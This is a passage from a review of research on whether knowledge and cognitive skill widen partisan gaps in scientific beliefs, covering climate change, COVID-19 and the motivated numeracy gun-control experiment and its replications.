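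The sample of politicians has several weaknesses. Response rates ranged from 21% in Australia and Norway to 85% in Flanders. They were between 25% and 36% in Czechia, Germany, Israel, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, and 69% in Wallonia. Right-wing politicians were slightly less likely to take part in some countries. The true gap is larger than the study found if the most skeptical of them stayed away, and smaller if the moderates did. The regression also gave each country or region equal weight, so 19 politicians in Luxembourg counted as much as 183 in Flanders. Still, the slope was steeper among politicians than among citizens in every country.

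### Why politicians might be more divided

Identity-protective cognition offers one explanation. A politician who breaks with the party can lose allies, a nomination or a seat, so the pressure to conform is probably stronger for politicians than for ordinary citizens. But a legislator's views can affect climate policy, which gives politicians more reason than citizens to get the facts right. If the pressure to conform explains the result, it must outweigh this incentive among right-wing politicians.

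Selection could produce the same pattern. People with strong views may be more likely to enter politics, and parties may prefer candidates who already agree with them. A right-wing party that picks its candidates from the more skeptical members of the public will send skeptics to parliament even if holding office has no effect on beliefs. Kotz and colleagues questioned each person only once, so their study cannot separate selection from the effect of the role. To do that, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they enter politics.

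Politicians may also have given their party's position instead of their own. They answered with a researcher present, while the citizens filled in an online survey. Kotz and colleagues raise the possibility of strategic answers, and note that a politician who opposes a climate policy might express doubts about the science to justify it. Their data are equally consistent with doubts about the science leading to opposition to the policy. Politicians also know better than most people which answer matches their party's position, so they could produce a wide partisan gap without reasoning about the evidence.

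Noise probably accounts for some of the difference too. Citizens may answer carelessly or have only a vague idea of what "left" and "right" mean, and either would flatten their slope. But the citizens' unstandardized slope is only about a third of the politicians' (−0.12 against −0.35 points of belief for each step to the right). Noise in political self-placement could explain that whole gap only if it made up about two-thirds of the variation in citizens' placements, which seems too much.

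Knowledge may still play a part. Politicians presumably know more about climate policy than the average graduate, and the study did not test what anyone knew. Schooling and political involvement are clearly related to the gap in different ways, but involved people tend to have more knowledge, stronger loyalty and more party discipline, so the effects of these are hard to separate.

### American officials

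The contrast between politicians and citizens looks less general in light of an American study. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 743 state and local officials and 2,000 members of the public in 2017, and added smaller samples for two of their eight factual questions. They had predicted that officials would be more polarized than the public. Officials were more accurate on average on every question, but the partisan gap was clearly wider among officials than among the public on only one, the number of fraudulent votes in the 2016 election.

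The adjusted gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the world had been warming over the past century was 0.16 among officials and 0.17 among the public, on a scale where 1 is the accurate answer. This result may differ from that of Kotz and colleagues because they asked about the cause of climate change. Local officials may also face less party pressure than members of a national parliament. Or ordinary Americans may already have been so divided over the climate that their officials could hardly be more divided.

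On the voter fraud question, the partisan gap was 0.30 among officials and 0.14 among the public. Among officials, it was wider for those who held elected office (0.33) than for appointed officials and staff (0.23). Officials with practical experience of running elections or counting votes through their jobs were about as divided as their colleagues. This pattern fits an explanation based on party role or selection better than one based on expertise, although politicians have an unusually direct stake in this question.

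## Which other scientific issues divide the well informed

Climate change could be a special case, since few scientific questions have played so large a part in party politics. Researchers have looked for the same pattern on other contested issues, including evolution, stem cells, vaccines, genetically modified (GM) food and COVID-19. The gap between groups widens with knowledge on only some of them. One proposed explanation is that this happens only once people treat their position on an issue as a sign of which group they belong to.

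### Six issues in the General Social Survey

Drummond and Fischhoff compared six issues using the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey. Respondents said whether they accepted human evolution and the Big Bang, whether they would eat GM food, how they weighed the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, whether the government should fund stem cell research, and how much climate change concerned them. The researchers tested whether political and religious gaps on each issue widened with general education, science courses taken in high school and college, and scores on an 11-point science literacy test.

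That made 36 tests, so they discussed only results significant at the 0.01 level. Sixteen tests met this standard. The political gap widened with all three measures on stem cells and evolution. On the Big Bang, it widened with general education and science courses, and on climate change, with science courses and literacy. Religious gaps also widened with at least two of the measures on stem cells, evolution and the Big Bang. None of the 12 tests on nanotechnology and GM food met the standard.

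The published coefficients roughly indicate whether these gaps take the weak or the strong form. The table shows the change in belief for each additional point on the literacy test, assuming that the average relation between literacy and belief holds for political moderates and that the interaction shifts it equally with each step toward either end of the seven-point political scale. The figures for evolution are in log-odds, and the others are in points on each question's scale.

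| | Extremely liberal | Extremely conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | +0.21 | −0.01 |
| Stem cell funding | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Climate change | +0.27 | −0.30 |

Polarization on evolution takes the weak form, since literacy makes almost no difference among the most conservative people. On the other two issues, it takes the strong form. However, the form can depend on the measure. When the same calculation uses science courses instead of test scores, polarization on evolution takes the strong form too.

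The climate regression includes only 141 respondents, because not everyone received every question. Its estimate also looks too large. It implies that an extremely conservative person with a perfect literacy score would be more than three points less concerned than one with a score of zero, although people's answers typically differed from the regression's predictions by only about one point. In a sample this small, only a large estimate can reach significance, so significant estimates tend to be exaggerated. The small sample may also explain why general education did not significantly widen the climate gap here, although it did in much larger surveys.

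The stem cell question was about government funding, so a gap in the answers does not necessarily reflect a disagreement about evidence. A well-informed conservative could accept everything scientists say about stem cells and still object to the research on moral grounds.

People who had more confidence in the scientific community were more likely to accept its findings on all five issues where the regression included trust. On climate change, the researchers could report only a simple correlation of 0.14. Differences in trust do not seem to fully explain why the gaps widened, because the widening on stem cells, evolution and the Big Bang remained after the regression controlled for trust. But the trust question was crude. It offered only three answers and asked about scientists in general, and someone might trust chemists but not evolutionary biologists. Trust may also have become more political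 since then. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that trust and distrust in science have both grown as part of a long-term political division.

### Seventeen issues in two samples

Pennycook and colleagues suspected that researchers had drawn broad conclusions from a few unusual issues, so they studied 17, including nuclear power, homeopathy and the heritability of IQ. They surveyed samples of 691 and 1,018 Americans. Their score for cognitive sophistication combined reflective thinking, openness to evidence and resistance to impressive-sounding nonsense. They measured this resistance by asking people how profound they found randomly generated sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events".

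Party and sophistication interacted on 12 of the 17 issues. The researchers then checked each party separately on these 12 for the strong form of polarization, in which agreement with the scientific position rises significantly with sophistication in one party and falls significantly in the other. They found it on no issue in the first sample and on three in the second: global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. The table shows how strongly sophistication correlated with the scientific position on these three issues and on two where the parties did not diverge.

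| | Democrats, first sample | Republicans, first sample | Democrats, second sample | Republicans, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Big Bang | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Vaccines | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| GM food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Of the 68 such correlations (17 issues, two parties and two samples), 40 linked greater sophistication to more agreement with the scientific position, six linked it to less, and 22 were not significant. Three of the six negative correlations came from a single question about gender re-transition. The other three were the negative figures for Republicans in the second sample.

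Careless answers might have contributed to those three. Nearly half of the second sample failed at least one attention check, and the researchers excluded no one. In that sample, people who found the nonsense sentences profound were also more likely to accept evolution and the Big Bang, which suggests that some respondents gave high ratings to whatever they read. This would raise acceptance among unsophisticated Republicans and make sophisticated ones look more skeptical by comparison. But the researchers report very similar correlations among people who passed the checks and people who failed them.

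### How far the two studies agree

The two papers' results are much closer than their seemingly opposite conclusions suggest. Both teams found that the gap widened on climate change, evolution and the Big Bang, but not on GM food. Yet Drummond and Fischhoff's title states that more knowledgeable people have more polarized beliefs, while Pennycook and colleagues report only weak evidence that sophistication makes partisans more biased.

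Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different standards. Drummond and Fischhoff count the weak form as polarization, while Pennycook and colleagues require the strong form. By the weaker standard, Pennycook and colleagues also found polarization on most of their 17 issues. The choice of issues also contributes. Two-thirds of Drummond and Fischhoff's issues already divided Americans politically, whereas party and ideology were only weakly related to belief on most of the 17.

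Together, the studies suggest that the weak form is fairly common in the United States. The strong form seems limited to a few issues, and even on those it appears in some samples but not others. Neither study supports a general rule that scientific knowledge drives political groups apart.

### COVID-19

Researchers were able to study COVID-19 while it was becoming a political issue. For *Ability-related political polarization in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Shoots-Reinhard, Goodwin and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,267 people in five waves from February to July 2020. Liberals reacted more negatively to the virus than conservatives and thought it riskier, and these differences were larger among people with greater verbal ability. Numeracy did not widen the gap in the same way. A nationally representative survey of 4,494 people gave similar results for perceived risk, with the pattern emerging over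 time.

This finding fits poorly with motivated numeracy. If people used numerical skill to defend their side, the most numerate should have been the most divided about a threat that the news described with case counts and death rates. Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues suggest that how much verbal knowledge people have, or how they apply it, matters more. Dolan (2021) reports in *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* that participants with greater verbal ability were more likely to get coronavirus news from outlets that matched their politics. Their views could therefore have diverged because they learned different things, although a wish to agree with their group might also have guided their choice of news.

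Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, compared three countries that faced the same virus in different political climates, surveying 642 to 689 people in each in March 2020. Their measure of sophistication combined science literacy, numeracy, reflective thinking and resistance to nonsense, but not verbal ability. American conservatives believed more falsehoods about the virus than liberals did (a correlation of 0.31) and thought it less risky. The political gap was not wider among more sophisticated people in any of the three countries. More sophisticated people held fewer false beliefs, whether they were liberal or conservative.

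In a second survey in December, the correlation between conservatism and false beliefs had risen to 0.51 in the United States, compared with 0.21 in Britain. This time, sophistication did interact with party identification in the United States. The table shows how sophistication correlated with four outcomes among people who identified strongly with a party.

| | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans |
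|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | −0.43 | −0.21 |
| Perceived risk | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Precautions such as masks | 0.24 | −0.17 |

The two negative correlations among strong Republicans outside the first row were not statistically significant, so this is again the weak form. Sophisticated Republicans still held fewer false beliefs than other Republicans, but sophistication made less difference among Republicans than among Democrats.

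The evidence that the gap began to widen with sophistication once the virus became political is weaker than it looks. The clearest interactions in December came from a detailed scale of party identification that the researchers had not used in March. They measured ideology in both surveys. For perceived risk, the interaction between ideology and sophistication was −0.06 each time, and for precautions it grew only from −0.05 to −0.10.

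Trust in news outlets accounted for some of the December pattern. After adjustment for trust in liberal and conservative media, the interaction between party identification and sophistication was no longer significant for false beliefs or precautions, but it remained significant for perceived risk. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that partisanship and media trust are hard to separate in the United States, so this result does not rule out an effect of identity.

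For vaccination, the result depends on the measure used. Sophistication did not widen the political gap in willingness to be vaccinated, but education did in a 2021 survey of 1,134 Americans. Hamilton (2024), in *Trumpism, climate and COVID*, estimated that the probability of refusing the vaccine fell with education from 25% to 10% among moderates, but only from 36% to 30% among extreme conservatives. More specific knowledge may also have helped. In late 2020, *Public attitude toward Covid‐19 vaccination* found that people's understanding of the coronavirus predicted their attitude to the vaccine better than their general education or knowledge of biology did.

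### The issues by pattern

| Issue (United States) | Gap between groups | Does it widen with knowledge or skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Large, political | Yes, in the weak or strong form depending on the survey |
| Evolution | Political and religious | Yes, usually in the weak form |
| Big Bang | Political and religious | Yes with education, but not with science literacy |
| Stem cell funding | Political and religious | Yes, probably in the strong form |
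| COVID-19 risk | Political, grew during 2020 | Yes with verbal ability, and with sophistication by December |
| COVID-19 vaccination | Political | Yes with education, no with sophistication |
| Vaccines in general | Small, political | No |
| Nanotechnology | Religious only | No |
| GM food | Little or none | No |

An issue's place in this table can change. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, put the same 17 statements to new American samples. In the first sample, of 470 people, more liberal people were more accepting of GM food, whereas Pennycook and colleagues had found almost no relation with politics. The issue may have become more political, or people who take surveys on Amazon's crowdwork site may differ from other Americans. Rekker found that the safety of GM food was among the least trusted of the scientific claims tested in ten European countries, but that climate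 change divided people most clearly by politics.

### The badge condition

In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) try to explain why identity-protective cognition affects so few issues. Americans do not divide into cultural camps over medical X-rays, power lines or the dangers of smoking. If people always judged risks by what suits their group, there should be many more such conflicts. The researchers admit that their model is "in danger of explaining everything and hence nothing" unless they add a further condition.

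They propose that an issue divides the well informed only when positions on it have become "badges of membership in, and loyalty to, competing groups". Normally, they argue, people learn from their own group which experts to believe, and different groups end up believing mostly the same experts, because a group that regularly misled its members about their health would not last. Groups stop agreeing on experts when people start using a risk to attack the other side, which makes disagreeing with one's own group look disloyal.

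Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer. Health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to the list of required vaccines with little publicity, and parents heard about it from their pediatricians. The manufacturer of the HPV vaccine instead campaigned for state legislatures to require it for schoolgirls. Many people first heard of it through partisan news coverage, and in 2007 and 2008 the proposals failed in dozens of states. In those years, well over 90% of children were getting the hepatitis B vaccine.

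The comparison is persuasive about how a dispute can start, but it uses a single pair of cases that the researchers chose after the outcome was known. It also does not show that the gap over the HPV vaccine was wider among better-informed people.

The General Social Survey results fit the condition well. The political gap widened with knowledge on the four issues that divided people politically, but not on the other two. Some of this match is to be expected, however, because two groups that agree when they know little and disagree when they know a lot will also disagree on average. An issue on which knowledge widens the gap will therefore tend to count as divided, whether or not anyone treats it as a badge of group identity.

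The 17 issues provide a larger test, and they fit the condition less closely. Party and sophistication interacted on nine of the 11 issues where party predicted belief, and on three of the six where it did not. That difference is in the direction the condition predicts, but with so few issues it could easily be chance. One exception was vaccines, where party predicted belief but the gap did not widen with sophistication. Another was essential oils, where party interacted with sophistication even though it did not predict belief.

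Nanotechnology is another exception. Religious fundamentalists were more skeptical of it, but the gap did not widen with education. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that religious groups had not publicized their positions enough for most people to know them. This may be correct, but if researchers can explain every exception by saying that people's views on the issue did not yet signal group membership, no exception can count as evidence against the condition.

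### Measuring the badge separately from the gap

To avoid this, researchers need evidence, independent of the gap itself, that an issue has become a badge. One way to get it is to ask people, and Pennycook and colleagues had a separate group of 203 people rate how politically divisive each of the 17 topics was. These ratings are independent of the gap, because most raters thought every topic was divisive, including several on which the parties barely differed. But the ratings did not predict which topics would divide the parties more as sophistication increased. For example, raters considered a question about the gender wage gap about as divisive as some of the issues with opposite slopes, but on that question sophistication made a difference only among Republicans.

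This counts against the condition, though not decisively. People may call GM food divisive just because they have heard arguments about it. But an opinion is a badge only if a person knows which answer their group expects and believes they would lose something by giving the wrong one. Researchers could ask about this directly, for example by asking people how their friends would react if they changed their mind.

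Dated political events offer another measure, because researchers can record them without knowing what the public thinks. In late February 2020, as Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues recount, President Trump played down the coronavirus and called it a "new hoax" while federal health officials were issuing warnings. Hamilton describes earlier work which concluded that only Trump's changing statements could explain how fast Republicans lost trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Britain fits this explanation, since Prime Minister Boris Johnson mostly deferred to experts and the public divided less. Canada fits less well. An early study found no members of its parliament playing down the pandemic on Twitter, yet in March 2020 the correlation between conservatism and false beliefs was almost as strong in Canada as in the United States (0.27 against 0.31).

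In two experiments, Pennycook and colleagues tried to make politics matter more. They asked people how far they agreed with arguments for and against human-caused climate change, and told half of them to view the arguments "through a political lens". If reflective people use their skill to defend their party, this instruction should have divided them most. The opposite happened in the second experiment, which had 911 participants. The results imply the following gaps, on a 100-point scale, between people's agreement with arguments that suited their party and their agreement with arguments that did not.

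| | No reflection problems solved | All reflection problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 6 | 38 |
| Political lens | 16 | 21 |

The most reflective people were much more divided than the least reflective when neither group received the instruction. The instruction reduced division among the most reflective people and increased it among the least reflective. The first experiment, with 808 people, showed a similar but less clear pattern. Perhaps reflective people took the instruction as a warning against partisanship. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stronger political motive makes skilled reasoners more polarized.

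The Zika experiment came closest to creating a new marker of cultural identity, because in spring 2016 views of the virus did not yet divide Americans along cultural lines. Kahan and colleagues gave 2,400 adults news stories with the same health information. One version presented Zika only as a public health problem, another quoted an activist group blaming its spread on global warming, and a third quoted a group blaming illegal immigration. People with different cultural worldviews reacted in opposite ways to the global warming story, and the immigration story reversed which side was more alarmed.

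The experiment shows that reading a few paragraphs can divide people over a new risk, and the researchers controlled the cause instead of inferring it from the gap. But it does not isolate the social value of belonging to a group, because the stories also added a factual claim from a partisan source. Someone who already doubted that the climate was warming had an ordinary reason to doubt that warming would spread Zika, and perhaps to trust the rest of the article less. Trump's statements about COVID-19 raise the same problem on a national scale. Republicans learned from them what loyal members of the party believed, but people who trusted Trump also got new information about the virus.

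## The gun-control data experiment and its replications

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested motivated numeracy, the selective use of numerical skill to defend one's group. They gave people a small table of made-up data with only one correct reading, so that answers could be marked right or wrong, unlike answers about how worried people are about a virus or the climate. Their experiment is the best-known evidence for motivated numeracy, but many other researchers have tried to repeat it, mostly without success.

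### How the task works

In the non-political version, people read that medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes. Rashes sometimes get better or worse without treatment, so the test compared patients who used the cream with patients who didn't:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People then had to decide whether patients who used the cream were more likely than those who didn't to get better or to get worse.

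Comparing the rates of improvement shows that patients who used the cream did worse. Of the 298 users, 223 (75%) got better, while 107 of the 128 non-users (84%) did. Most people instead take one of two shortcuts, both of which make the cream look effective. Some read only the top row, where 223 users got better and 75 got worse, and ignore what happened without the cream. Others read only the left column, where 223 people got better with the cream and 107 without it, and ignore that more than twice as many people used it.

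Some people saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped. In that version, 75% of users and 84% of non-users got worse, so the cream helped, but either shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

For the political version, the researchers kept the numbers and changed the labels. The top row now described cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the bottom row described cities that had not. The columns gave the number of cities where crime fell and the number where it rose. Again, the researchers swapped the column headings for some people:

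| Heading above 223 and 107 | Answer from either shortcut | Correct answer | Whose politics the correct answer suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime fell | The ban reduced crime | The ban increased crime | Conservatives |
| Crime rose | The ban increased crime | The ban reduced crime | Liberals |

This tests for bias because the arithmetic is the same in every version and participants are assigned a version at random. If conservatives do better when the data count against the ban and liberals do better when the data support it, a difference in mathematical ability can't be the reason. The skin-cream versions are a control, since politics should make no difference there.

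If people misread evidence because they lack skill, the most numerate should get the right answer whichever side it favors, and the gap between the parties should shrink as numeracy rises. Motivated numeracy predicts that the gap will instead be widest among the most numerate. On this account, numerate people accept a shortcut when they like its answer and do the division only when they don't. Less numerate people can't do the division reliably, so they will often be stuck with an answer they dislike.

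### The original result

In spring 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave each of 1,111 American adults one of the four versions and a nine-question numeracy test, on which the average score was 3.7. In all, 59% of people misread the table and chose the wrong answer, more than would have by guessing. Among the top tenth in numeracy, 75% got the skin-cream problem right, but only 57% got the gun-control problem right.

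The researchers then used a regression to predict how a fairly typical liberal Democrat and conservative Republican would respond if they got either three or seven answers right on the numeracy test. The table shows how much the higher score raised each one's chance of reading the gun-control data correctly, in percentage points with 95% margins of error.

| | Liberal Democrat | Conservative Republican |
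|---|---|---|
| Correct answer suits their politics | 32 (±20) | 21 (±16) |
| Correct answer goes against their politics | 11 (±20) | 3 (±16) |

On these estimates, higher numeracy improved people's accuracy almost four times as much when the correct answer suited their politics as when it didn't. The gap in accuracy between those two conditions was 25 percentage points at the lower numeracy score and 45 at the higher one. Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin-cream data, whatever their numeracy.

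The evidence for motivated numeracy is the increase from 25 to 45 points. That 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points. The experiment therefore measured partisan bias fairly well but gave only a rough estimate of how much numeracy added to it.

Kahan and colleagues considered whether people had simply picked their own side's answer without looking at the numbers. They argue that if so, less numerate partisans would have done as well as numerate ones when the data supported their side, and the less numerate did worse. This is a good argument that loyalty alone does not explain everyone's answers. But the researchers recorded only which answer people chose, so they could not check whether the numerate partisans who got it right had compared the rates.

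A person of average politics and numeracy was also 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it decreased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban to fail. If so, people's existing beliefs about guns affected how they read the table, and such beliefs could also explain part of the partisan gap.

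### Successes, failures and what counts as either

*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reports that Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and found the effect again. It also reports that an independent Australian study, Nurse and Grant's *I'll See It When I Believe It* (2019), found the effect among 504 participants using climate change instead of gun control.

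Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, reviewed replication attempts by other teams. They counted one success (the Australian experiment), three mixed results and six failures. Connor and colleagues' list is more favorable and includes two American papers that Stagnaro and colleagues leave out.

Counts like these depend on how people define the effect. Connor and colleagues state in their summary that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", and in the same sentence that numerate people were not more polarized. They found that people read the data in a way that suited their politics, which is partisan bias. The distinctive claim of motivated numeracy is that this bias grows with numeracy.

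### The dispute over small samples

The argument over replication began with a small study of students, Ballarini and Sloman's (2017) *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, which found that students were biased in general but that the more numerate ones were not more biased. When the students had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate ones were more likely than the others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs.

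Kahan objected to Ballarini and Sloman's claim that they had "failed to replicate" the effect. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces the resulting emails. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a different phrase. Sloman conceded that the study was not a direct replication but stood by the result, arguing that each student had solved several problems and that the pattern was the opposite of what he and Ballarini had expected.

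Kahan was right about this study. In a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Brandt says that it began with 66 students, 1% of them conservative, and that the researchers then excluded some of the students. Connor and colleagues put the final number at 55. A margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if 1,111 people give a margin of 16 points, 55 people would give one of about 70. Having each student solve several problems would narrow this somewhat, but it can't make up for the lack of conservatives.

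Kahan and Peters replied more generally in their own paper. According to Stagnaro and colleagues' summary, they argued that a test of motivated numeracy needs a large sample that reflects the range of ordinary Americans, and that replications may have failed because they used small convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit). With a sample of mostly numerate liberals, it would be hard to tell how numeracy affects conservatives or how less numerate people of either party respond.

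### Larger replications and their weaknesses

The reply also applies to some of the larger failed replications. Connor and colleagues gave 746 people, most of them British, a table of data on whether a stricter immigration policy reduced radicalization. People's answers leaned toward their worldview, but this bias did not clearly depend on numeracy (p = 0.72 and 0.87 on two measures of worldview). However, the researchers had planned for 1,600 participants and ran out of money. The numeracy test was also too easy. People averaged 5.4 out of 7, and those above the average read the table correctly only slightly more often than those below it (46% against 40%). Because the test barely separated good readers of the table from bad ones, the study provides little evidence about how good readers use their skill.

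Other failed replications have different problems. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) describes an American experiment by Baker and others that used easy, intermediate and difficult tables on several political topics. Bias appeared even with the easy tables, and it was no greater among numerate people. But one of the difficult tables compared 25 good and 7 bad outcomes with 32 good and 18 bad ones. The rates of good outcomes are 78% and 64%, so someone who reads only the top row gets the right answer. Motivated numeracy is about who looks past a misleading shortcut, so a table whose shortcut gives the right answer is a poor test of it.

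In Sweden, Lind and others tested 1,015 people on the effects of taking in refugees. Gustafsson and colleagues report that 69% of people were correct when the answer suited their outlook and 51% when it didn't, and that numerate people were not more biased. The sample was about as large as the original one, so having too few participants is a less likely explanation for the failure to replicate the link between numeracy and bias.

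The COVID-19 versions of the experiment did not find the bias. In late October 2020, Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans made-up data on topics such as masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine (*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 2022). Democrats and Republicans read the data about equally well whichever side it favored, and numeracy did not change this. Stagnaro and colleagues list another failure to find the bias, in a study by Chung and others of whether incentives affect motivated numeracy during the pandemic.

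Maguire and colleagues conclude that people relied on what they already believed about each topic. The clearest evidence came from a nonpolitical question about whether a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu. 84% of people answered correctly when the data showed that it was, but 91% answered incorrectly when the data showed that it wasn't.

This is good evidence that people's expectations affect how they read data, but it is weaker evidence against motivated numeracy. In most other versions of the experiment, more numerate people read the political tables more accurately than others did, but in this one they did not. If skill didn't help anyone read the data, the study had little chance of showing that people used it selectively. The researchers also had to guess which answers would suit each party. They expected Democrats to be more receptive than Republicans to data showing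 that a vaccine had side effects, because leading Democrats had expressed doubts about a vaccine released under President Trump. It isn't obvious that most voters saw it that way.

In the largest of these replications, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson and colleagues (2021) set out their hypotheses and analysis in advance, tested about 3,000 people, and got mixed results. They found no general tendency for numeracy to increase partisan bias, according to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024).

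### A test designed to meet the objection

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to answer Kahan and Peters's objection about samples. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits randomly selected American households instead of accepting volunteers. Before starting, they checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. They registered their plan in advance and tested 2,355 people, about twice as many as the original study.

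Each person saw a table about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. The table used the numbers from the original experiment, so both shortcuts still gave the wrong answer.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate but not more biased. Numeracy improved accuracy almost equally for welcome answers (a slope of 0.111) and unwelcome ones (0.110), and the interaction between numeracy and whether the answer was welcome was 0.002 (p = 0.94). In the original study, numeracy had helped only about a quarter as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones.

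On gun control alone, the result tended in the opposite direction from the original finding. People below the median in numeracy were 19 points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their views, while people above the median were only 2 points more likely. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), and with fewer than 500 people per topic, it could easily be due to chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that wasn't significant either (p = 0.069).

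The differences between the experiments seem unlikely to have removed the effect of numeracy on bias while leaving the bias itself in place. The researchers asked people for their position on the topic before showing them the table, which may have reminded everyone of their politics. Four of the topics were new, and people may care less about them than about guns. But the researchers had chosen topics that strongly divided Democrats and Republicans in an earlier test, and the theory of motivated numeracy is supposed to apply to any such issue. The partisan bias also appeared as expected, so people did respond to the politics of the questions.

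People's beliefs about the specific policy did not fully explain the bias. After adjustment for those beliefs, people were still about 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues take this as support for some form of motivated reasoning, but not for the idea that skill makes it worse.

### Party or prior opinion

Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 American adults from Amazon's crowdwork site the original gun-control and skin-cream problems. Each person saw the data in a table and on number lines, one after the other, and the main analyses used only the format that came first. In the planned test, numeracy did not widen the gap between liberals and conservatives. One version showed a significant interaction, but it ran opposite to the prediction, with numeracy helping liberals more than conservatives on data that suited conservatives.

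In an unplanned analysis, the researchers then replaced people's politics with their opinion, given before they saw the data, on whether gun control or the cream was likely to work. This time numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with their opinion. The same thing happened with the skin cream, which has nothing to do with politics. Yu and Opfer conclude that motivated numeracy exists but protects people's prior beliefs rather than their political identity.

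The details make this hard to accept. With the skin cream, people were right 37% of the time when the data agreed with their opinion and 61% when it contradicted their opinion. With gun control, the figures were 50% and 52%. If people were protecting their beliefs, they should have done better when the data agreed with them. More numerate people also did worse than others in both versions where the correct answer was a decrease in rashes or crime, which suggests that something other than skill affected the answers. The planned test also has a weakness, because politics correlated only loosely (0.24) with opinions about gun control in this sample. This experiment therefore adds little to the case for or against motivated numeracy.

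### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The original experiment could not show how people reached their answers. McKenna and Dunning (2024) also examined people's reasons in three studies of gun-control data with 2,799 participants in total (*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*). In the first two studies, people were right more often when the data agreed with their politics. Numeracy and effort each made correct reasoning more likely, but neither was related to the size of the bias.

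According to motivated numeracy, numerate people should answer correctly more often when they like the correct answer, because they dislike what the shortcut implies and go on to compare the rates. McKenna and Dunning found that people did reach the right conclusion more often when they liked it but, contrary to this explanation, were no better at finding a valid reason for it.

The handgun table shows how someone could do this. Suppose crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. A liberal might notice that crime fell in 75 cities with a ban and only 21 without one, and conclude that the ban works. The conclusion is correct, but the reasoning is faulty because it ignores how many more cities had a ban. Finding a comparison like this takes no special skill with numbers, which would explain why numerate people were not more biased.

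McKenna and Dunning also tested two simpler explanations. Their second study indicated that the bias did not come from people guessing because they had to choose an answer. Their third study tested whether people were stating their side's view without caring about the data. People's reasons somewhat influenced how they judged several further scenarios, so they seem to have partly believed those reasons. McKenna and Dunning call this process "expressive rationalization", in which people find a convenient reason for the conclusion they prefer, whether or not the reason is valid. Statistical training did not reduce the bias.

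### Where the motive enters

Kahan's explanation faces a further objection even if the original result is correct. The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) reconstructs Kahan's proposed mechanism and argues that it involves a lot of motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. If so, the effect of numeracy would not support identity-protective cognition in the way Kahan thinks it does.

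According to this argument, a numerate liberal first takes a shortcut. If the result counts against gun control, the liberal is unhappy enough to check it, compares the rates, and reaches the conclusion that the data support. The wish to defend gun control prompts the calculation but does not distort it. If the shortcut favors gun control, the liberal stops there and makes an ordinary mistake.

Kahan could answer that people can steer toward a conclusion by choosing when to check. An accountant who rechecks only the bills that seem too high will end up with biased accounts, even if every recheck is accurate. This seems right, so a motive could still bias beliefs this way. But this is different from clever partisans using their skill to explain away evidence. On Kahan's own account, partisans in the handgun task get the right answer whenever they use their skill, and their errors come from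 not using it.

If people make biased errors because they stop working through the data too early, making the data easier to read should reduce those errors. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this in Britain with made-up data on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism. People's answers at first leaned toward their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. This fits the idea that people fall back on their beliefs when a problem is too much work. However, they may still have wanted a particular answer but found it harder to defend once they saw the percentages.

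Yu and Opfer's number lines also made the data easier to read, raising accuracy from 43% to 56%. However, they helped no more with the gun-control data than with the skin-cream data, so they seem to have reduced mistakes in general rather than political bias.

### Evidence beyond the table

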